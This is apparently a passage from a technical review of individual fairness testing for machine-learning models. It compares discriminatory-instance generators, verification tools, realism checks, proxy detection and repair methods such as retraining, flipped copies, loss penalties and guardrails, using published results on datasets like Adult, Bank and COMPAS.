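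The counts from guided searches barely reflect the difference between the Bank and Adult models either. AFT found 1.7 times as many instances for Bank as for Adult, and ExpGA found almost equal numbers. Themis, which samples at random, found 25 times as many, close to the true ratio of 23. Its counts reflect that ratio only if it tests about the same number of samples on both models. Themis evidently tested many more samples in an hour on some of the other models, so its raw counts do not follow the share throughout the table.

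The counting convention is easier to examine on COMPAS, where the regions are so small that a million draws would have covered them completely. Dividing each count by its share gives about 1.11 million possible inputs for race and 556,000 for gender, for the same dataset. The factor of two would make sense if one count included both members of each pair and the other only one. AFT's count for race is also almost exactly half of BoxQTE's. AFT found 99.5% of the pairs if its count includes one sample per pair and BoxQTE's includes both, but it missed about half of them if the two counts use the same convention.

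BoxQTE needs access to the trees, so an outside auditor who sees only predictions cannot use it. The number of boxes usually grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, and Zhao and colleagues leave scaling to future work. They also suggest training a tree ensemble to imitate another kind of model and applying BoxQTE to the imitation. The regions would then be approximate, so the tester would have to check each instance on the original model.

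### What an empty search shows

If a tester draws 10,000 inputs uniformly and none is discriminatory, the formula for random draws gives 95% confidence that the share of discriminatory inputs is below about 0.03%. Adult has 4.81 × 10⁹ possible inputs, so up to about 1.4 million of them could still be discriminatory.

If n uniform draws produce no hits, the 95% upper limit on the hit rate is roughly 3/n. For Adult, lowering this limit to the equivalent of a single input would take about 14 billion draws, three times the number of possible inputs. Testing every input once would take less work and show for certain whether any of them is a hit.

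A guided search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because its samples are not uniform and each one may depend on those before it. For race in the Law School dataset, 0.09% of inputs were discriminatory, but neither AFT nor SG found any in an hour. Themis found 75 by random sampling. With a share of 0.09%, 10,000 uniform draws would find no discriminatory inputs only about once in 8,000 attempts. AFT was the most productive of the four older generators on average, so a generator's good record on other models does not make an empty result reliable.

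Udeshi and colleagues say that if Aequitas finds no discriminatory inputs, the model is fair with high probability. Aequitas samples uniformly in its global phase, so those draws can only put an upper limit on how common discriminatory inputs are. If 1,000 global draws find none, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.3% of the input space, which for Adult still allows about 14 million discriminatory inputs.

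Sampling real records has the same weakness. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, one check takes 100 random records from a dataset, changes the sensitive feature of each to a random value, and repeats this 100 times. For age in four models trained on the Bank dataset, none of the 10,000 changes altered a prediction. Yet PyCT, a solver-based tool, found a discriminatory instance in each model. The search took about half a minute for one model and ten hours for another.

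PyCT can miss instances too. It tested 1,500 samples on a German Credit model for more than 52,000 seconds without finding discrimination by sex. Fairify, an earlier verification tool, found an instance in the same model.

### Proving that no instances exist

Verification aims to prove that a model has no discriminatory instances. PyFair, which extends PyCT, does this for neural networks by placing two copies of the network side by side. Both copies receive the same non-sensitive features, but each has its own sensitive features. The combined network outputs 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so the model has a discriminatory instance exactly when some input makes the combined network output 1.

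PyFair explores the combined network by negating one condition at a time, as SG does with its trees, but PyFair's conditions determine whether each neuron is active. If a new input produces different labels, PyFair has found an instance. If it works through every pattern of active and inactive neurons without finding one, it has proved that none exists.

The number of patterns makes this difficult. A network with 10 neurons that can each be active or inactive has up to 1,024 patterns, and two copies side by side have up to about a million. Many of these patterns are impossible, but the solver has to rule them out.

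When several features were sensitive at once, PyFair found discriminatory instances in 15 of 17 networks. On one of the remaining two, it stopped after about half an hour without finding an instance or a proof, and on the other it timed out. Neither result shows that the network is fair.

Proofs of fairness were harder to obtain. The experimenters created networks that were certain to be fair with respect to age by setting the weights from the age input to zero. PyFair verified two of five such networks within the 1,800-second limit, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798. The other three timed out, even though inspecting the weights is enough to establish that age has no effect.

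A proof also depends on the definition of fairness and on how faithfully the tool represents the model. HyFair, which also combines search with verification, certified two Bank models as fair. In the same comparison by Akash and colleagues, Fairify found an average of 0.6 discriminatory instances per run in one of these models and 8.4 in the other. PyCT also found instances in models with the same names. HyFair ignores score differences of up to 0.05, so it can accept a pair that gets two different decisions. That could explain the conflict with PyCT, which compares labels. But Akash and colleagues say they took the 0.05 threshold from Fairify, so the conflict between HyFair and Fairify more likely comes from an error or from differences in how they represent the network. A tester can settle such a conflict by running the original model on the reported pair.

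## Do the generated instances describe people who could exist?

Running the model on a pair shows whether the two decisions differ, but not whether anyone could have those feature values. Perturbation often changes one feature without adjusting the others, so it can produce a ten-year-old borrower. Changing the sensitive feature can also create a contradiction, such as a woman whose recorded relationship is still "husband". Even a realistic pair cannot reveal discrimination through related features, such as an applicant's postcode.

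### Impossible combinations

*Latent Imitator* uses the example of a ten-year-old borrower to argue that unnatural instances give a false estimate of a model's fairness. If a bank never lends to children, it doesn't matter in practice whether its model would approve a ten-year-old boy and refuse a ten-year-old girl. *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity* (Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues, 2024) found in a preliminary evaluation that many instances from leading generators may be invalid. It suggests that testers look only for discriminatory instances that are valid.

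Restricting the permitted values partly solves the problem. DICE, the generator by Monjezi and colleagues, keeps age within a valid range. They warn that changing sensitive features can still produce unrealistic people and false positives, and they suggest adding rules that link features, such as a minimum age for being married. A range limit excludes the ten-year-old, but excluding an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience requires a rule that links age to experience. Someone has to write these rules, and a dataset with 20 features has 190 pairs to consider.

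A generator can also look for partners among real records, as CausalFT's repair step does, but this limits how many pairs it can use.

### How LIMI searches among realistic records

LIMI, the generator in *Latent Imitator*, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of perturbing features directly. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The first, the generator network, turns a list of random numbers into an artificial record. The second learns to distinguish artificial records from real ones. As both improve, the artificial records come to resemble those in the dataset.

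The list of random numbers is a latent vector, and the set of all such vectors is the latent space. LIMI searches this space, where a small move can change several features at once, in combinations that the network has learned from real data. A move that lowers someone's age, for example, should also lower their years of work experience.

1. It trains a GAN on the dataset, which took 13 minutes on average in the experiments.
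2. It draws a million latent vectors, turns each into a record and runs the tested model on it.
3. It keeps the records that the model classifies with a confidence above 0.7 and resamples them to get 50,000 for each decision.
4. It fits a flat boundary, w · z + b = 0, between the two groups of latent vectors. This is a surrogate for the model's decision boundary.
5. It moves each of the million vectors straight onto the boundary. If u is the direction of w with length 1, and d is the vector's distance from the boundary (negative on one side), the new vector is z₀ = z − d·u.
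6. It adds a candidate on each side, z₀ + λu and z₀ − λu, because the model's real boundary is probably curved.
7. It turns the three candidates into records and changes the sensitive feature in each, stopping at the first discriminatory instance.

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the boundary is 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ − 1 = 0. The vector (3, 4) is 4 units from the boundary, so LIMI subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) from it to reach (0.6, 0.8) on the boundary. With the standard λ of 0.3, the other two candidates are (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56).

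The boundary helps find discriminatory instances because a change in the sensitive feature is more likely to alter a close decision. Replacing the fitted boundary with a random one cut the average yield on Adult from 56,637 instances to 8,418 when only z₀ was used. Over all datasets, adding the two side candidates doubled the yield. *Latent Imitator* also argues that decision boundaries run close to most real data, which would make records near them more natural. That may not hold for a model that classifies most people with confidence. The GAN probably contributes more to naturalness, since it produces realistic records elsewhere in the latent space too.

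When each generator ran for an hour, LIMI found on average 9.42 times as many instances as the six older generators. For neural networks, it found three times as many as ExpGA, the strongest of the six. For a random forest trained on a medical dataset, it found only slightly more than SG (3,958 versus 3,865). LIMI also needs a million predictions before it tests its first pair, which would take about 17 minutes for an auditor limited to 1,000 queries per second.

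### What the naturalness score measures

*Latent Imitator* scores naturalness by comparing a set of discriminatory instances with the original dataset. Half of the score depends on how closely each feature's distribution matches. The other half depends on how closely the relationships between pairs of features match, such as the correlation between age and working hours or the frequency of each combination of sex and occupation. A perfect match scores 100%. The table covers neural networks for seven combinations of dataset and sensitive feature.

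| Generator | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 80.1 | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| NeuronFair | 63.9 | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| ADF | 63.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| EIDIG | 63.5 | 74.0 | 69.0 |
| Aequitas | 46.2 | 69.5 | 58.3 |
| ExpGA | 41.2 | 64.8 | 55.3 |
| SG | 41.8 | 55.5 | 48.6 |

LIMI leads NeuronFair by about 12 percentage points and the average of all six by 19.65. It also did better on two other kinds of measure, one of which uses classifiers to tell generated records from real ones.

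However, a high score does not mean that each person could exist. Suppose a dataset has 13 features, and half of its people are husbands recorded as men and half are wives recorded as women. A generator that assigned sex at random would give half of its people contradictory records. That pair of features would score 50%, but if the other 77 pairs matched perfectly, the overall score would still be 99.7%.

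A low score doesn't prove that the people are impossible either. The invented lender discriminates only among applicants with middling scores, so even real applicants whom it discriminates against would differ from the whole population. A more informative test would compare generated instances with real records whose decision changes when the sensitive feature does.

The score also leaves out the partners. LIMI creates each partner by changing only the sensitive feature, so a realistic record of a husband can still produce a partner who is female but listed as a husband. *Latent Imitator* reports that the sensitive features are not significantly correlated with any others, and gives average correlations between 0.05 and 0.10 for the four datasets. But an average can be low even when one correlation is strong, and a correlation means little for categories with arbitrary codes.

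### When changing one feature contradicts another

*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) measures these relationships with mutual information, which is how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 for independent features. If two features each have two equally common values and one determines the other, it is 0.69. In Adult, it is 0.27 for sex and relationship and 0.12 for sex and marital status. In COMPAS, the highest value involving sex or race is 0.02.

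The TabChange method changes only the chosen feature if its mutual information with every other feature is at most 0.1. Otherwise, it uses three neural networks. An encoder compresses a record into a short code. If the chosen feature is sex, a discriminator tries to predict the person's sex from the code, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. A decoder then learns to rebuild the record from the code and the person's sex. To change a man's record into a woman's, TabChange encodes it and decodes the result with "female", which may also change "husband" to "wife".

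Dahal and Kacker compared TabChange with two other generative methods. They extracted rules from each dataset and counted a changed record as natural if it satisfied them. A record was valid if it was natural and no other method had produced a natural record closer to the original. These are six of the eleven results for a single feature (ACS is a dataset on public health insurance):

| Dataset and feature | Method used by TabChange | Natural (%) | Valid (%) | Valid, best other method (%) |
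|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | Simple change | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
| COMPAS, race | Simple change | 100 | 100 | 12.2 |
| German Credit, age | Simple change | 43 | 43 | 32 |
| Adult, sex | Neural networks | 99.8 | 63.9 | 32.8 |
| ACS, sex | Neural networks | 99.1 | 1.5 | 97.4 |
| Bank, age | Neural networks | 96.7 | 3.8 | 85.3 |

TabChange had the highest share of valid records in eight of the eleven cases, but in five of those it changed only the one feature. Doing so is an advantage on this measure, because no record with a different value for that feature can be closer to the original. TabChange used its neural networks in the other six cases and came first in three. So the results support changing only one feature when relationships are weak, but they do not show that TabChange's networks are reliably better than the alternatives when relationships are strong.

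For German Credit, 57% of the records broke a rule after a simple change of age, even though age had a mutual information of only 0.04 with its most closely related feature. Some rules may involve several features at once, and comparing only two features can miss them. Others may hold only by chance in a dataset of 1,000 people, so an automatic rule can treat a rare person as impossible.

TabChange also makes the result of a fairness test harder to interpret. When it changed sex in Adult, the new record was at an average distance of 2.75 from the original, which is about the distance for changing four categorical features, including sex. As with CausalFT's relaxed pairs, a different decision could then be due to another feature, such as occupation. The networks also learn from associations in the data. If the women in a survey work fewer hours, the decoder may reduce a man's hours when it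 changes his recorded sex, and no dataset can show whether shorter hours would justify a different decision.

### Which features should stay the same?

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, leave that judgement to a regulator who certifies a bank's loan system. The regulator lists the sensitive features and the "allowed" ones, which the bank may use even though they are related to a sensitive feature. The regulator would allow salary, for example, only if the bank showed a business need for it. A model is fair if changing an applicant's sensitive features, while keeping the allowed features the same, never changes the decision. Any other feature that depends on a sensitive one changes with it.

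In one of their examples, a bank approves a loan if the amount is low or the applicant's salary is high. Women always have low salaries and men always have high ones. The bank refuses a woman who asks for a large loan, but if she were a man, her salary would be high and she would get the loan. The system is therefore fair only if salary is an allowed feature. However, it always passes the ordinary pair test, because that test holds salary constant.

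Allowing a feature can also make a fair system appear unfair. Suppose women have low impulsivity, men have high impulsivity and high salaries, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan. If salary becomes an allowed feature, the test changes a low-paid woman's gender but keeps her salary the same. Her impulsivity rises under the causal model, and the bank refuses her. The unfair result depends on a low-paid man, who could not exist in this example, so a causal model alone does not prevent the test from generating impossible people.

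Chockler and Halpern avoid some contradictions. If religion and churchgoing are both sensitive, changing them independently could produce a Jewish applicant who regularly goes to church, so their test changes religion and lets churchgoing change as a result. Alvarez and Ruggieri, in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, apply a similar idea to decisions a classifier has already made. They ask what the outcome would have been for a person who complains of discrimination if their protected status had been different, and they build the comparison group around that altered version of the person.

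### Discrimination through other features

In 2016, Amazon used software to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. Galhotra and colleagues recount that it excluded minority neighbourhoods without explicitly considering race, so a pair test for race would have found no discrimination. The software relied on proxies, which are features that carry information about a sensitive feature.

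Some proxies are effects of the sensitive feature, and a causal test changes them with it. But a bank might also collect the religious holidays that applicants mention on social media. In the bank's model these are just another input with no connection to religion. Chockler and Halpern therefore want the regulator to check every input that is not allowed. For a sensitive feature X and a set of such inputs Y, the check requires

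|P(X = x) − P(X = x | Y = y)| / sd(X) < ε,

where sd(X) is the standard deviation of X and ε is a limit that the regulator chooses. Suppose half of all applicants are purple, which makes the standard deviation 0.5, but 80% of those from one postcode are. The result is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so a regulator with a limit of 0.1 would reject the postcode as an input. The check works only for groups large enough to give reliable percentages.

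The regulator repeats the check among people with the same values of the allowed features, because two inputs can together reveal a sensitive feature even if neither does alone. Pet ownership, for example, may be equally common among men and women but be associated with a high salary only among men. An allowed feature can also secretly encode a sensitive one. A bank that converts salaries into its own units could record 87,325 as 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman, so the regulator has to inspect how the bank calculates its inputs.

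These checks apply to the inputs, so the postcode would fail even if the model ignored it. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, test whether the model uses the information. They train an auxiliary model g to predict the sensitive feature from the other features, then compare its gradient with that of the tested model f. For one sensitive feature, the most successful version calculates

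|∇f · ∇g| / (‖∇f‖ ‖∇g‖).

The result is 1 if the changes that most affect the predicted race also most affect the decision, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a lender ignores group but scores applicants as 2i + s + 2p, where i is income, s is savings and p is a rating of their postcode, and that only p helps to predict group. The gradient is (2, 1, 2) for the score and (0, 0, 1) for the predicted group, so the result is 2/3. If the lender ignored the postcode too, the result would be 0.

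fAux creates no partner, so it can use real records without introducing contradictions. Castiglione and colleagues evaluated it on eight artificial datasets with a known amount of bias. They measured average precision, which is 1 when a test ranks every unfair case above every fair one. The version of fAux described above scored between 0.82 and 1.00, while FlipTest, which generates partners with a GAN, scored between 0.43 and 0.88. When the bias in the data was weak, fAux could do no better than guessing. It also requires gradients and an accurate auxiliary model.

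fAux also cannot distinguish a proxy from a legitimate reason. If men earn more than women, income helps to predict gender, and a lender that relies on income may get a high score. Castiglione and colleagues describe a similar case, with credit cards, as discrimination, but a regulator who had made income an allowed feature would disagree.

### When do realistic inputs matter?

Galhotra and colleagues warn that testing only real-world inputs can hide discrimination. If every past applicant to the invented lender had at most 11 points or at least 15 before group was counted, changing the group in their records would never alter a decision. But the lender would still give three extra points to group 1, so the decision for the next applicant with 13 points would depend on group. Even a record of a person who could not exist can provide evidence, because if changing race alone changes the output,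 the model uses race.

Chockler and Halpern care only about the feature values of actual applicants. They prove that checking fairness for every possible input is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. But checking one applicant takes one run for each combination of sensitive values, so a regulator can check a large sample of past applicants and keep checking new ones. This would eventually reveal the invented lender's rule, though possibly only after someone had been denied a loan because of it.

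Galhotra and colleagues are right if the purpose is to find out whether a program uses a forbidden feature at all, or to look for problems before the first customers apply. But for estimating how many people a model treats unfairly, or deciding which failures to repair first, Chockler and Halpern are right. A neural network's output for a ten-year-old borrower is a guess, because the training data include no such borrowers, and even thousands of these instances are weak evidence of how the model treats the bank's customers.

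Realistic testing requires data that developers often lack. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a South American software company, including nine data scientists and four testers. Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing, and most of it was improvised. Interviewees mentioned time pressure, a lack of suitable tools, and too little data on under-represented groups. Some filled the gaps in the data with simulated data or with people generated by GANs. Realism is hardest to ensure for under-represented groups because a GAN has few examples of their members to learn from, and LIMI would have the same difficulty.

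The four projects in the study involved sign language, facial recognition, education and energy, so they may not represent how banks test loan models. But methods that need hand-written rules, a causal graph or a list of allowed features would add work for teams that already report having too little time.

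## Does retraining on the instances make a model fairer?

Developers usually repair a model by labelling the discriminatory instances, adding some or all of them to the original training data, and retraining the model. They then repeat the search to see whether it finds fewer instances. Retraining often lowers the count, but in experiments by Quan and colleagues it achieved much less than a simpler method that needs no generator.

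### Choosing the labels

A generated applicant has no recorded outcome, so the developer has to choose one. The model's own predictions are unsuitable because they differ within the pair, and a new model trained on them would learn the same discrimination. Udeshi and colleagues suggest using the majority vote of several classifiers. However, they consider labelling a separate problem and do not describe how they labelled the instances in their own experiments.

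A majority vote can give the two samples of a pair different labels. If all the classifiers learned from the same biased records, most of them may refuse one applicant and approve the other.

Even when both versions of an applicant get the same label, the choice of label affects who benefits. An applicant to the invented lender with income 5 and savings 3 has 13 points, and gets a loan only with group 1's three-point bonus. Labelling both versions of this applicant "approved" would train a new model to extend the bonus to group 0, and labelling both "refused" would train it to drop the bonus. Either choice removes the discrimination, but the second leaves fewer people with loans.

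### How Aequitas retrains a model

Udeshi and colleagues warn against adding every instance, because generated samples do not follow the distribution of the real data. For the fair SVM, Aequitas produced about 251,000 discriminatory inputs, nearly eight times the number of training records. In the invented lender example, every discriminatory applicant has 12 to 14 points, so a training set made up mostly of them would contain few applicants who clearly qualify or clearly do not.

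Aequitas therefore tries gradually larger additions:

1. It draws a random percentage, between 1% and 2% in the first round, 2% and 4% in the second, 4% and 8% in the third, and so on.
2. It adds randomly chosen instances to the original training data, in a number equal to that percentage of the data's size.
3. It trains a new model.
4. It uses uniform random inputs to estimate what share of all inputs is discriminatory, for both the current model and the new one.
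5. If the new model has the lower share, it becomes the current model and the next round begins. Otherwise the process stops and returns the current model.

The process also stops if the percentage exceeds 100.

Udeshi and colleagues say that this guarantees a reduction. The guarantee depends on step 5, which discards any model with a worse estimate. But if the first new model is no better than the original, Aequitas returns the original and there is no reduction. Step 5 also compares only estimates, so if the two models are equally discriminatory, random error will make the new one look better about half the time. Stopping at the first failure can also miss an improvement, since adding 20% might help even if adding 3% did not.

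In the experiments, the estimate fell for all six income classifiers, with gender as the sensitive feature:

| Classifier | Discriminatory inputs before (%) | After (%) | Reduction (%) | Instances added (% of training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.48 | 0.027 | 94.4 | 10.6 |
| SVM | 0.33 | 0.12 | 63.5 | 26.9 |
| Neural network | 0.39 | 0.28 | 30.1 | 23.7 |
| Fair SVM | 3.86 | 2.89 | 25.2 | 15.6 |
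| Random forest | 8.84 | 6.68 | 24.5 | 32.4 |
| Ensemble | 7.73 | 6.06 | 21.6 | 28.3 |

The average reduction is 43.2%, but the decision tree and the SVM account for much of it, and the median is 28%. The two most discriminatory classifiers improved least in relative terms, and more than 6% of inputs remained discriminatory for both.

The SVM's result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its share of discriminatory inputs was 0.14% to 0.51% before retraining, and the upper end of the interval after retraining was also 0.14%. In a separate test of the same classifier, 0.18% of random inputs were discriminatory. With that as the starting share, the reduction would be a third instead of nearly two thirds.

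Udeshi and colleagues do not report how accurate the classifiers were after retraining, so the cost of these improvements is unknown.

### Flipped copies and a penalty for gaps

Quan and colleagues compared several ways to repair neural networks on five datasets. For retraining, they added all the instances that EIDIG had found for every combination of sensitive features. Udeshi and colleagues advise against adding all the instances at once, so the comparison may understate what a gradual method can do.

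The simplest alternative to retraining on generated instances is to copy each training record, change the sensitive feature, and keep the label. If a record describes a woman who repaid a loan, the copy describes a man with the same finances who also repaid it.

Quan and colleagues' own repair changes the quantity that training minimises to

L = L_cls + λ Σ fitness(x),

where L_cls is the usual cross-entropy loss and x runs over the training records. The fitness of x is the same sum of output gaps that directs GRFT's genetic algorithm. The weight λ, which is 1 in the experiments, sets how much these gaps matter compared with correct predictions.

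For the invented lender's applicant with 13 points, cutting the bonus from three points to one would reduce the gap from 0.64 to 0.20. The penalty also applies to pairs that get the same decision. An applicant with 10 points is refused in either group, but the gap of 0.17 still adds to the loss.

The table shows how many instances GRFT found before and after each repair, averaged over the sensitive features tested for each dataset.

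| Dataset | Unrepaired | Retrained on instances | Flipped copies | Penalty for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 476,989 | 92,804 | 7,284 | 1,145 |
| Bank | 138,389 | 91,530 | 7,931 | 400 |
| German Credit | 367,765 | 144,650 | 14,773 | 12,471 |
| COMPAS | 372 | 928 | 241 | 31 |
| Law School | 545,584 | 405,760 | 5,858 | 206 |
| Average of the five | 305,820 | 147,134 | 7,217 | 2,851 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 80.4 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

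Retraining on instances cut the average by 52%, flipped copies cut it by 98%, and the penalty cut it by 99%. On COMPAS, retraining on instances made matters worse, with the count rising from 372 to 928. (The 241 for flipped copies on COMPAS may be a misprint, since the detailed results average 41.)

Flipped copies probably work well because they make the sensitive feature useless for predicting the label. With two genders, for example, the enlarged dataset contains every person once as a man and once as a woman, with the same label. Generated instances counteract the original bias only where the generator found them, and their labels may be wrong. The labels of flipped copies come from real records, although those records may reflect past discrimination.

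On average, the penalty left 60.5% fewer instances than flipped copies did. The advantage was smallest on German Credit, at 16%, and that dataset accounts for most of the instances that remained. However, the penalty lowered accuracy less there, from 76.2% to 74.4%, while flipped copies lowered it to 71.2%.

Three more elaborate repair methods did worse by this count than retraining on the instances. Faire, which weakens neurons linked to the sensitive feature, left an average of 278,344 instances, and on three of the five datasets GRFT found more instances after the repair than before it. CARE, which adjusts the neurons it identifies as the cause, left 196,784. RULER, which uses adversarial training, left 196,444.

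A repair can also weaken after training. Developers often quantize a network, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on a small device. When Quan and colleagues fully quantized the networks trained on flipped copies, the counts for German Credit rose to three to four times their previous level. Most of that increase appeared at the lowest level of quantization they tried. The combined total for the other four datasets rose by only about 6%.

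### When no instances means no useful predictions

Another repair in the comparison, multitask learning, trains a second classifier to predict the sensitive feature. The main network's loss falls when this classifier does badly, which should discourage the network from storing information about gender or race.

None of the six generators found a discriminatory instance in the multitask models for German Credit and COMPAS because, Quan and colleagues explain, the models gave every input the same answer. Judged by the count alone, these would be the best repairs in the experiment, but accuracy fell from 76.2% to 67.3% on German Credit and from 65.5% to 53.0% on COMPAS.

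A model that always gives the more common answer can be right about most people, so an accuracy of 67.3% does not look like a complete failure. A developer should therefore compare a repaired model with that baseline as well as with the original. Measuring group fairness would not reveal the problem either, because a model that approves everyone or refuses everyone has equal approval rates across groups.

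On the other three datasets, multitask learning often increased discrimination. Quan and colleagues report that ADF found 2.24 times as many instances in the repaired models as in the unrepaired ones, but they compared an average over three datasets with an average over all five. On the same three datasets, ADF found about 1.6 times as many.

### Has anyone tested the repair independently?

If the generator that supplied the training data also checks the result, a lower count may only show that the model has improved where that generator searches. Quan and colleagues' results allow a partial test, because EIDIG supplied the instances and five other generators also searched the retrained models. These are averages over the five datasets:

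| Generator | Unrepaired | Retrained on EIDIG's instances | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | 138,732 | 23,984 | 83 |
| EIDIG | 150,672 | 35,179 | 77 |
| ADF | 146,628 | 46,161 | 69 |
| LIMI | 11,365 | 4,758 | 58 |
| GRFT | 305,820 | 147,134 | 52 |
| ExpGA | 13,283 | 6,565 | 51 |

Checking only with EIDIG would suggest that retraining removed about three quarters of the problem, while checking with GRFT or ExpGA would suggest about half. The three generators that use gradients show the largest reductions. They may search similar parts of the input space, so that retraining on EIDIG's instances repaired the parts that all three search. Retraining may also have made the gradients harder to follow. On COMPAS, even the check with EIDIG showed the failure, as its count rose from 257 to 744.

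The penalty for gaps needs an independent check even more, because it directly reduces the score that guides GRFT's search. If GRFT finds few instances, the model may discriminate less, the search may have less to guide it, or both. The other five generators also found few instances, averaging between 209 and 827, which supports the repair. But ExpGA found 602 instances on Adult with the penalty and 326 after training on flipped copies, so the generators do not all rank the two repairs the same way.

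Udeshi and colleagues sensibly use uniform random sampling, which avoids the dependence on guided search. However, they choose a model because its estimate is low, so that estimate will tend to be slightly too low. Drawing a fresh set of random inputs after the last round would correct this. Quan and colleagues report only counts from the generators.

Du and Chen also retrained models on samples generated with CausalFT and report that the models became more robust to bias in nearly all cases. The same caution applies to this result. It would be most convincing if tests with uniform sampling or a generator that doesn't use CausalFT confirmed it.

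### Finding rules for where a model discriminates

*Fairness Invariants* presents Remi, a tool that describes the regions where a model discriminates, without changing the model. Remi labels each pair "fair" if the two decisions match and "unfair" if they differ, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. For a loan model, the tree predicts whose loan depends on a sensitive feature, rather than who gets a loan, as an ordinary surrogate tree would. Each path to a mostly unfair group becomes a rule.

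One test uses a small hiring program that considers only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where lower is better. It hires anyone with a rank of 5 or less, and anyone else whose experience minus rank is above −5. Ethnicity is not an input, but in the simulated population one ethnic group has ranks 5 higher. Remi changes the rank along with ethnicity, so it can detect ethnicity's indirect effect on hiring.

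The program hires an applicant with rank 16 and 13 years of experience because experience minus rank is −3. With the other ethnicity, the same applicant has rank 21 and a difference of −8, so the program rejects them. Remi found a rule that covers this applicant. It applies to ranks from about 14.6 to 17.3 and experience from about 12 to 14.8 years when the change in ethnicity raises the rank. The rule accounts for 301 of the 2,250 discriminatory instances among 30,000 simulated applicants.

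Remi uses the rules as guardrails. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system refers the case to a person instead of deciding automatically. For the hiring program, this reduced discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2, but it also flagged 2,670 applicants whom the program treated fairly. If these counts refer to the 30,000 simulated applicants, about one in six would need human review, and more than half of those reviews would be unnecessary.

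Part of the difficulty is that each rule describes a box of feature values, while the boundary of a discriminatory region may be diagonal. Describing the invented lender's diagonal band exactly takes six rules, one for each income from 2 to 7. For neural networks trained on Adult, Remi produced more than 400 rules per network, averaging at least 14 conditions each, which is a lot for a developer to read.

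*Fairness Invariants* also compares guardrails with retraining. For one Adult network, these are the numbers of instances before and after:

| Source of the instances | Before | After retraining | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 7,571 | 4,111 |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 15,687 | 4,234 |
| LIMI | 38,049 | 13,338 | 4,294 |

Retraining on Themis's random instances slightly increased the count. In another network, retraining on ExpGA's instances raised it from 20,481 to 24,652. The guardrails left about 4,200 instances regardless of which generator supplied them, so their reduction ranges from 43% to 89% in this table mainly because the starting counts differ.

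A third network came close to giving everyone the same output. After retraining on instances from either ExpGA or LIMI, its accuracy was 76%, but its F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies the people in one class, was 0.00 because it correctly identified almost no high earners. More than 11,000 discriminatory instances still remained in each case, so retraining made the network much less useful without making it fair.

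Guardrails do not change the model, so they avoid that damage but do not make the model fairer. The outcome for the people they flag depends on whether the reviewer treats those people equally.

### What happens to group fairness?

Neither Udeshi and colleagues nor Quan and colleagues report whether their repairs narrowed the gap in approval rates between groups. Du and Chen cite evidence that individual and group fairness can be correlated, but a repair can improve one without improving the other.

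Suppose half of the invented lender's applicants from group 0 have 16 points and the other half have 10. In group 1, half have 13 points before the bonus and half have 10. With its bonus for group 1, the lender approves half of each group.

Removing the bonus or giving it to both groups leaves no discriminatory instances, so counting these instances cannot distinguish the two repairs. If the bonus is removed, which corresponds to labelling the discriminatory pairs "refused", the lender still approves half of group 0 but now refuses everyone in group 1. If both groups get the bonus, which corresponds to labelling the pairs "approved", the lender approves half of each group, as before.
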